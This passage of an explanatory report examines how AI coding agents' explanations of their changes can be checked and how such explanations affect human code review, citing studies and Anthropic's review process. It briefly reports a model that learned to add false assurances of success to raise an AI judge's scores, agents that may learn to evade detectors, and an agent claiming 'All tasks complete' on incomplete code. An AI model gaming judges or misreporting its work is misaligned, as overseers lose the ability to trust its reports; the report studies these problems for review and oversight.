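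Yang and colleagues also excluded the hardest claims from the test, those that couldn't be judged from the surviving records, along with technical failures and uninterpretable output. The 93.06% therefore covers only claims that a person could judge from the record. Walk-throughs probably contain more claims that can't be judged this way, such as "the provider limits bursts" when the agent never looked it up. A walk-through checker needs a third label for these, such as "can't be determined from the record", and the published results can't show how well FaithDetector would apply it.

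Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations may contain some of the same errors the detector makes. They recommend using the detector to support reviewers, who should check the evidence themselves and look most closely at the claims that determine what they merge or deploy.

It is also risky for a system to revise its tour, or train its agent, until the detector raises no more flags. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims encourages omission, and that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it. They cite a model trained to simulate software environments, which learned to add assurances of success to its output. Its scores from an AI judge went up, but its accuracy didn't. Running a coverage check alongside the detector would show whether a tour had passed by skipping code, but not whether it had become vague.

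### Turning an explanation into a test

A record shows what happened during the agent's run, but a reviewer may need to know what the code does in cases the agent never tried. Yang and colleagues describe a database task that required the same indexes, which speed up searches, on new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But the tests hadn't covered tables that already had a certain kind of key. For those tables, the code stopped early and never restored the missing indexes.

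*AutoCodeSherpa* (Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury, 2025) turns an explanation of a bug into something a computer can run on many cases. It divides the explanation into three conditions. The table applies these conditions to the first version of the retry code, which had no limit on its waits and failed the 20-second checkout test.

| Condition | What it describes | In the retry example |
|---|---|---|
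| Input | The inputs that trigger the bug | The client is set to make six or more attempts, and all of them fail |
| Infection | The wrong state inside the program | The waits in `with_retries` add up to more than 20 seconds |
| Output | The visible fault | The checkout exceeds its time allowance |

The input and output conditions form a property-based test, which generates many inputs that meet the input condition and checks each result against the output condition. Without a limit, the waits between *n* attempts total 2^(n−1) − 1 seconds, which is 15 seconds for five attempts and 31 for six, so the bug first appears at six attempts.

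The same test can then run on the repaired code. With the five-second limit, six attempts wait a total of 17 seconds and pass, but seven wait 22 seconds and fail. A test of only six attempts would have missed this failure. It may not be a defect if nobody plans to change the number of attempts, but any claim in a tour that the limit "keeps retries within the checkout's allowance" should include "for up to six attempts".

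AutoCodeSherpa builds its tests from a written bug report. A model lists several inputs that should trigger the bug, generalises them into a property-based test and runs it. If some inputs fail for unrelated reasons or don't fail at all, the model revises the test. Other agents then find the suspicious code and write infection conditions, which must be true whenever the bug occurs and false during unrelated tests.

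Kang, who also helped build AutoSD, and his colleagues tested the system with GPT-5 mini on 500 reported problems in open-source Python projects. It produced a test for 433 of them. The input condition was correct in 85.7% of the tests, the output condition in 79.0%, and both in 73.4%. The system produced infection conditions for only 289 problems, and 79.7% of those conditions were correct. Only 51.6% of the tests were correct before any revision, so running an explanation and correcting it helped considerably. It cost roughly $1 per problem.

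The explanations can still point to the wrong place. One bug report for Django, a framework for building websites, concerned a function called `urlize`. Django has two functions with that name, one of which simply calls the other. The bug was in the function being called, but AutoCodeSherpa's explanation focused on the one calling it. Kang and colleagues conclude that the tool's explanations sometimes describe something that accompanies the bug instead of its cause.

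### How much does a passing test prove?

Kang and colleagues also used the tests to judge 396 patches that another AI agent had written. They decided which patches were correct by running the benchmark's own tests and comparing the patches with the developers' fixes.

| Patch | Passed AutoCodeSherpa's test | Failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (151) | 132 | 19 |
| Incorrect (245) | 140 | 105 |

Overall, 38% of the patches were correct. Of those that passed the test, 49% were correct, so a pass was only modest evidence that a patch was correct. A failure was stronger evidence, since 85% of the patches that failed were incorrect, compared with 62% overall. The test still improved on earlier tools, which rejected 29 and 47 of the incorrect patches.

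In 53 of the 140 wrong passes, the test checked only that an error no longer occurred, so a patch could pass by suppressing the error and returning a wrong answer. In another 51, the bug report didn't fully specify what the program should do. In most of the rest, the patch fixed the reported problem but the developers' own fix went further, so calling those patches incorrect is rather harsh. A tour that cites a passing test should therefore describe what the test checks.

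No test can confirm why an agent wrote a piece of code, because the code behaves the same way whatever the reason. Suppose one agent sets the limit to five seconds because the checkout test failed, and another copies the number from an old project. If they write identical code, every test will give the same result for both.

Tests can still check the facts that a stated motive relies on. A reviewer could run the checkout test on the version without a limit. If it passed, "because the checkout test failed" would be in serious doubt. If it failed, the reason would remain possible but unproven. A burst of requests to the provider's test service might show that a limit exists, but not that the agent knew about it or acted on it. Even a trajectory that never mentions the limit can't rule this out, because the agent might have learned about it in training.

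### What would it cost to test a reason?

To test whether the stated reason motivated the change, someone has to rerun the agent with and without that reason. The table uses Wang and Zhang's average cost per task, with 20 runs per condition unless stated otherwise. More expensive agents would raise the costs in proportion.

| Test | Runs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One reason | 40 | $26 |
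| One reason, with half the margin of error (80 runs in each condition) | 160 | $103 |
| Two reasons, separately and together | 80 | $52 |
| Ten reasons, one at a time against a shared set of normal runs | 220 | $142 |

These amounts are too high to spend on every sentence of every tour, since $26 would pay for about 2,900 HalluJudge checks. They are affordable for checking the explanation of an important decision, such as an agent's choice to weaken a security check.

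The setup is harder to arrange than the funding. The researcher needs the repository as it was when the agent started, along with the same model, instructions, tools and test environment. Yang and colleagues note that nobody can restore the original environments from the transcripts they studied. An outside reviewer with only a pull request therefore can't run this test properly. The team that ran the agent could, if it had saved a working copy of the environment and still had access to the same version of the model. The company that makes the agent is best placed to run the test because it controls the model and can run it in bulk.

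A team could avoid repeating earlier work by saving the agent's files and messages just before the choice and restarting from there. But if any of the saved messages already mentioned the reason, the team would have to restart from a point before it appeared.

Some reasons are also hard to remove. If the agent read about the burst limit in a repository document, the team can delete the document and run the agent again. But if the agent knew about the limit from training, the team could only tell it that the provider has no such limit, which might influence the agent in other ways.

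A tour generator can avoid most of this work by claiming less. It could replace the sentence about retries with: "If every attempt fails, the client waits 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5 seconds between attempts. The agent added the five-second limit after the checkout test failed, and that test then passed." A reviewer can confirm the waits from the code and the rest from the trajectory. The word "after" states only the order of events, though readers may still infer a cause from it.

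## Do explanations help reviewers judge code, or persuade them to approve it?

Checking every sentence of a walk-through doesn't show whether it improves reviewers' decisions. An explanation can affect how well reviewers understand a change, how many defects they find, how long they take and how much they trust what they read. It can improve some of these and harm others. For example, a walk-through of the retry change might correctly describe the waits between attempts and say that the checkout test passes. A reviewer who reads it may understand the change sooner, finish faster and feel more confident, but may see no need to look at the checkout page's timeout, which the walk-through doesn't mention.

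Greater trust is useful only if reviewers trust good work more than bad work. Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output or explanation when it is wrong, so an experiment can detect it only if the AI is sometimes wrong. A simple measure of how well people tell right from wrong is:

discrimination = P(accept when the AI is right) − P(accept when the AI is wrong)

Suppose reviewers accept 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. An explanation that raises these rates to 85% and 55% has persuaded reviewers without helping them judge, because the gap between them is still 30 percentage points. If the explanation instead changed the rates to 80% and 25%, it would have helped, because the gap would have grown to 55 points.

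### An experiment in which the AI was always right

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people to accept or reject nine real pull requests. These changed short Python programs that implement basic algorithms. GPT-4o, now an old model, recommended a decision on each pull request. Each participant saw three pull requests at each of three levels of explanation.

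| What appeared with the code | Trust, out of 5 | Decisions that matched the AI's | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and written feedback (about 320 words) | 3.77 | 89.2% | 148 seconds |
| The same, plus detailed explanations tied to highlighted code (about 470 more words) | 3.99 | 77.5% | 166 seconds |

Participants trusted the AI significantly more with the full explanations than with none, and agreed with it significantly more often with the written feedback than with none. The other differences in trust and agreement, and the differences in time, weren't significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the fall in agreement from 89.2% to 77.5% may be due to chance.

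The text explained an AI's verdict on the code, not why the author wrote it that way. A tour usually doesn't include a verdict, but presenting every choice as sensible comes close to recommending approval.

Every recommendation also matched the project's real decision, so the experiment measured only how often people follow good advice. The written feedback led people to agree with the AI more often, but it might have done the same if the advice had been bad. Agreeing with the AI didn't always mean approving the code, since the AI recommended rejecting five of the nine changes.

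Gao and colleagues suggest that more detail gives reviewers more to question. Every response that doubted or disagreed with the AI's reasoning came from the condition with the fullest explanations. One participant found the AI's argument plausible but thought its recommendation contradicted that argument, and so accepted a change that both the AI and the project had rejected. The participant seems to have read carefully, but made the wrong decision by the experiment's standard. Gao and colleagues propose a follow-up that includes flawed recommendations, which could test whether such scrutiny improves reviewers' decisions.

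The review times suggest that participants didn't read everything closely. At 240 words a minute, the written feedback would take 80 seconds to read, more than half the average review time in that condition. Yet those reviews took no longer than reviews with no text to read, so participants must have skimmed the feedback or spent less time on the code. The fullest version would take more than three minutes to read, longer than the average review. Participants had to hover over highlighted code to see the detailed explanations, and may have opened few of them.

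A programming error also made some pull requests more likely to appear with a particular level of explanation, so some of the apparent effect of the explanations may come from differences between the pull requests.

### When the AI is sometimes wrong

Earlier research on other kinds of tasks had mixed results. Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's answer even when it is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to check.

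*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of code that was sometimes wrong. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. Each of 86 Python programmers judged ten assertions, some correct and some not, that language models had written for short functions. Most assertions came with a comment describing them in ordinary language.

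One function, `common`, returns the values that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returns [1]. The incorrect assertion looks sensible, but it compares the result with [1, 1], which keeps the repeated value from the first list, so it raises an error.

Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately, but only 49% of the incorrect ones. If everyone who misjudged an incorrect assertion accepted it, participants accepted correct assertions 23 percentage points more often than incorrect ones (74% versus 51%). They were about equally confident on both, at roughly 4 out of 5, although they were wrong about twice as often on the incorrect assertions.

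Comments made no significant difference to accuracy overall, but that result partly reflects the flawed comments the researchers included on purpose. Some comments matched the assertion exactly, while others added a condition, left one out or did both. Accurate comments might help more than the average suggests.

Participants made less accurate judgements with poor comments than with accurate ones. The odds ratio was 0.58, which would lower someone's accuracy from 62% to about 49%. Participants were also more confident with poor comments (4.25 out of 5) than with no comment (3.99). The accuracy result doesn't compare poor comments with no comment, so it doesn't establish that a poor comment is worse for accuracy than none. Together, the results suggest that a wrong explanation can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate.

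The comments may have helped so little because they didn't make the assertions much easier to check. When a comment restates an assertion in English, the programmer still has to compare the assertion with the function, which takes most of the effort. In a follow-up study, ten developers thought aloud as they judged assertions, and they often compared each part of an assertion with the function's documentation. A wrong assertion can pass that comparison if it uses all the expected ideas but combines them incorrectly. An example input such as [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] would be much easier to check, because the programmer could run it. The small AutoSD experiment, whose explanations included the results of debugging steps, weakly supports this idea.

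Explanatory text can also influence whether people use code. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025), 173 programmers worked on a coding problem and received an AI's solution either with or without comments. The researchers measured adoption by how closely each person's submitted code resembled the AI's. Comments made a significant difference to adoption, regardless of the programmer's expertise. This measure doesn't show whether people were right to use the AI's solution.

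### Does a label change how people review?

Reviewers also bring expectations about who wrote the code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files while a camera-based tracker followed their eyes. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as the work of a fictional AI tool. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a piece of code with the label and others saw it without.

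Participants spent longer looking at labelled code, up to 60% longer when it was more complex. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers treat as a sign of thoroughness, stayed about the same. In interviews, 20 of the 32 said they judged both kinds of code by the same criteria. The other 12 described a change, such as paying more attention to whether the logic was correct.

The extra time may come partly from the prompts in the labels, not only from the belief that an AI wrote the code. Each label was a highlighted block containing the prompt supposedly given to the tool, and 14 participants used the prompt in their review. One prompt asked for a conversion from Celsius to Kelvin. The code did that, but its description said it converted Celsius to Fahrenheit. A reviewer who compared all three could see that the description was wrong. A tour could easily show the original request,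 which would give reviewers a second source, besides the code, for checking an explanation.

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't count how many of those faults participants found. They cite an eye-tracking study by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked longer at faulty code tended to find more bugs, but that correlation doesn't show that a label would help people find more. The experiment by Singh and colleagues didn't establish that labelling code as human or AI work changed developers' decisions. Labels may only make people take longer to reach the same verdict.

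These results also differ from what reviewers say about themselves. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 146 people said they were less willing to accept a refactoring without further explanation if it came from an AI rather than a person, and only 21 said they were more willing. Reviewers may want more explanation from an AI and still make similar decisions about the code.

### How the description frames the change

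Most reviewers read a pull request's description before its code, so the description could influence what they look for. The evidence here comes from past pull requests, where good descriptions often accompany good changes.

*The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (2026) analyses 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects for eight recommended elements, such as the purpose of the change and an explanation of the code. Stating what kind of feedback the submitter wants was the best predictor of acceptance and reviewer engagement. Such a request might help reviewers focus, but experienced contributors may also be more likely to write one.

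*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) reports that reviewers responded faster to agents' pull requests when the descriptions were more structured. The paper notes that those changes may have been simpler or better written. Some pull requests with little structure and a negative tone were merged anyway.

A controlled experiment could give groups of reviewers the same diff with different descriptions, including some that confidently describe a defect as a feature, and count the defects each group misses. Rahman and colleagues call for related experiments on how statements of ownership and summaries of what the AI wrote affect approval.

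### A summary first, or help on request?

The timing of an explanation may matter as well as its content. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared two arrangements at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Ten employees each reviewed two of the company's pull requests with an AI assistant. For one, the assistant began with a summary of the main changes and possible concerns. For the other, it answered only when the reviewer asked a question, and the researchers encouraged specific questions over requests for a general summary. They rotated which pull request came with which arrangement.

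Participants generally preferred the summary first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. They said the assistant helped them understand code faster and review it more thoroughly, but also mentioned false alarms and doubts about whether to trust the assistant. The researchers relied on interviews and observation and didn't measure how many defects people found, so the experiment is better evidence of what reviewers like than of how well they review.

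The preference for a summary on unfamiliar code is understandable, since newcomers gain more from a correct summary, but it is risky because they are less likely to notice errors in one. Four of the ten participants belonged to the team that owned the code, so they might recognise a wrong summary.

Aðalsteinsson and colleagues designed the silent version partly because of this risk. They cite research by Tufano and colleagues suggesting that automatically highlighted lines can make reviewers miss other important parts of the code. A tour could have the same effect, because each stop directs attention to some lines and away from others.

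### Ways to reduce over-reliance

Reading the code before the explanation gives reviewers a chance to form their own view. The WirelessCar experiment doesn't show that this improves decisions, and the AI reviewers in the trajectory study did no better overall when they read the code first than when they began with the record. Reading the code first would also remove much of a tour's benefit for someone who can't yet make sense of the change. A compromise would be to show the order and grouping of the stops from the start but hide each stop's explanation until the reviewer has read its code, though this also needs testing.

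Another approach is to show uncertainty. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a summary that keeps each claim beside its evidence and visibly marks low-confidence claims. This might help people like the programmers in the study by Kaufman and colleagues, who judged incorrect assertions much less accurately than correct ones but with similar confidence. But the proposal gives no evidence that reviewers respond well to the markers. The markers also rely on the agent's judgement, so they would miss any doubt the agent never had, such as one about the checkout page's timeout. A separate checker that labels claims as "not settled by the record" would depend less on the agent noticing its own mistakes.

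Rejected alternatives can also help reviewers by showing that a decision was open to question. In *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, the Java developer Paul Bakker (2026) gives the example of a submitter who names a new interface, lists two other names they considered and asks for a better one. In another example, the submitter has reversed a default setting, explains why this should be safe, and asks what failures they might have missed. A reviewer is probably more likely to disagree when invited to. Bakker's advice agrees with the finding that requests for specific feedback predict engagement, but his article is opinion and the finding is a correlation. Inviting disagreement this way also depends on the submitter knowing which decisions are doubtful.

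A tool could also include questions that test the reviewer's understanding. For the retry change, one might be "Can the client start its last attempt before the checkout page times out?" To answer, the reviewer has to add up the waits and look at code outside the diff. Reviewers would just answer yes to a question such as "Do you understand the retry limit?" None of the experiments above tested such questions, but Gao and colleagues tried something related. After some people in their pilot study finished very quickly, they required a written reason for every decision in the main study. The fastest reviews still took only 11 to 13 seconds. Aporia's users didn't always engage with its design questions either.

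### How much text is too much?

Bakker's main complaint is that agents typically describe a pull request by summarizing every change, at such length that it takes time just to learn what the pull request is about. He recommends that submitters state in one sentence what changed and why, say what feedback they need, and preferably write the description themselves. If nothing needs discussion and the team has enough trust and automated checks, he would merge the change without further review.

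He expects the developer who submits a change to understand its effects and risks, even without knowing every line. That division of labour is sensible if the developer has worked out those effects and risks independently. But a short description by a developer who relied on the agent's account may repeat the agent's error and look more trustworthy because a person wrote it.

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, people agreed with the AI most often when they had the feedback without the detailed explanations. If that difference is real, shorter text isn't automatically safer, because a brief justification may make a recommendation seem reasonable without giving the reviewer enough detail to challenge it. A good short tour would therefore cut descriptions of obvious edits before cutting evidence, exceptions or doubts. Even a short tour of the retry change has room for the five-word qualifier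 "for up to six attempts".

The placement of an explanation matters too. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), a study of AI review tools on GitHub, developers ignored most AI comments that applied to a whole pull request, but comments on a particular hunk led to changes more often. Of the valid comments written by people, 60% led to changes, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% for the AI tools. Acting on a comment doesn't prove that it was right, but the results support putting an explanation next to the code it concerns.

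### Where the Claude Code team keeps human review

Some teams respond to the shortage of reviewers' attention by asking people to review fewer changes. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang and two colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe a process in which automated tools do most of the reading. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code. Other Claude agents look for bugs and security problems, and unresolved findings block the change. The team wants most pull requests to need no more than one person, who may be the author, without increasing reverted changes or incidents.

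A classifier reads each change and assigns it a level of risk. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」* ("Still worn out by pull requests?"), a Japanese trade-press summary of the post, gives these examples:

| Risk | Typical changes | People who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a switch that can turn them off | None, if automated checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as the automatic updater and system prompts | One |
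| High | The riskiest code and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can flag a change for review by another person even when the risk level doesn't require it, and some parts of the code always need human approval. The team has no mechanism yet to tighten these rules automatically if reverts or incidents rise. According to @IT, the team's engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human review.

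Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. These figures are encouraging, but they come from the company that sells the reviewer, and better models or other safeguards may explain some of the improvement. The total number of reverts could still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the total would have risen by 20%. Counting reverts also misses defects that nobody noticed or that the team fixed with a new change.

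In November 2026, Anthropic launched a beta product based on a similar approach. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026), a customer's team decides which changes Claude may approve and which need a person. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run the approval agent in observe-only mode. Another agent fixes problems and posts a comment after each update explaining what it changed and how to undo it. The undo instructions help a team recover from a wrong decision even if the explanation is incomplete.

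The Claude Code team also accepts that reviewers won't know the whole program. It says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code (InfoQ, *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code*, 2026). According to @IT, team members who want to understand part of the program ask Claude for a written explanation, which takes a few minutes and reflects the current code. Writing explanations on demand avoids relying on outdated documents. But a new explanation can still be wrong about the code, and if nobody recorded the reasons behind the code, any reasons it gives are guesses.
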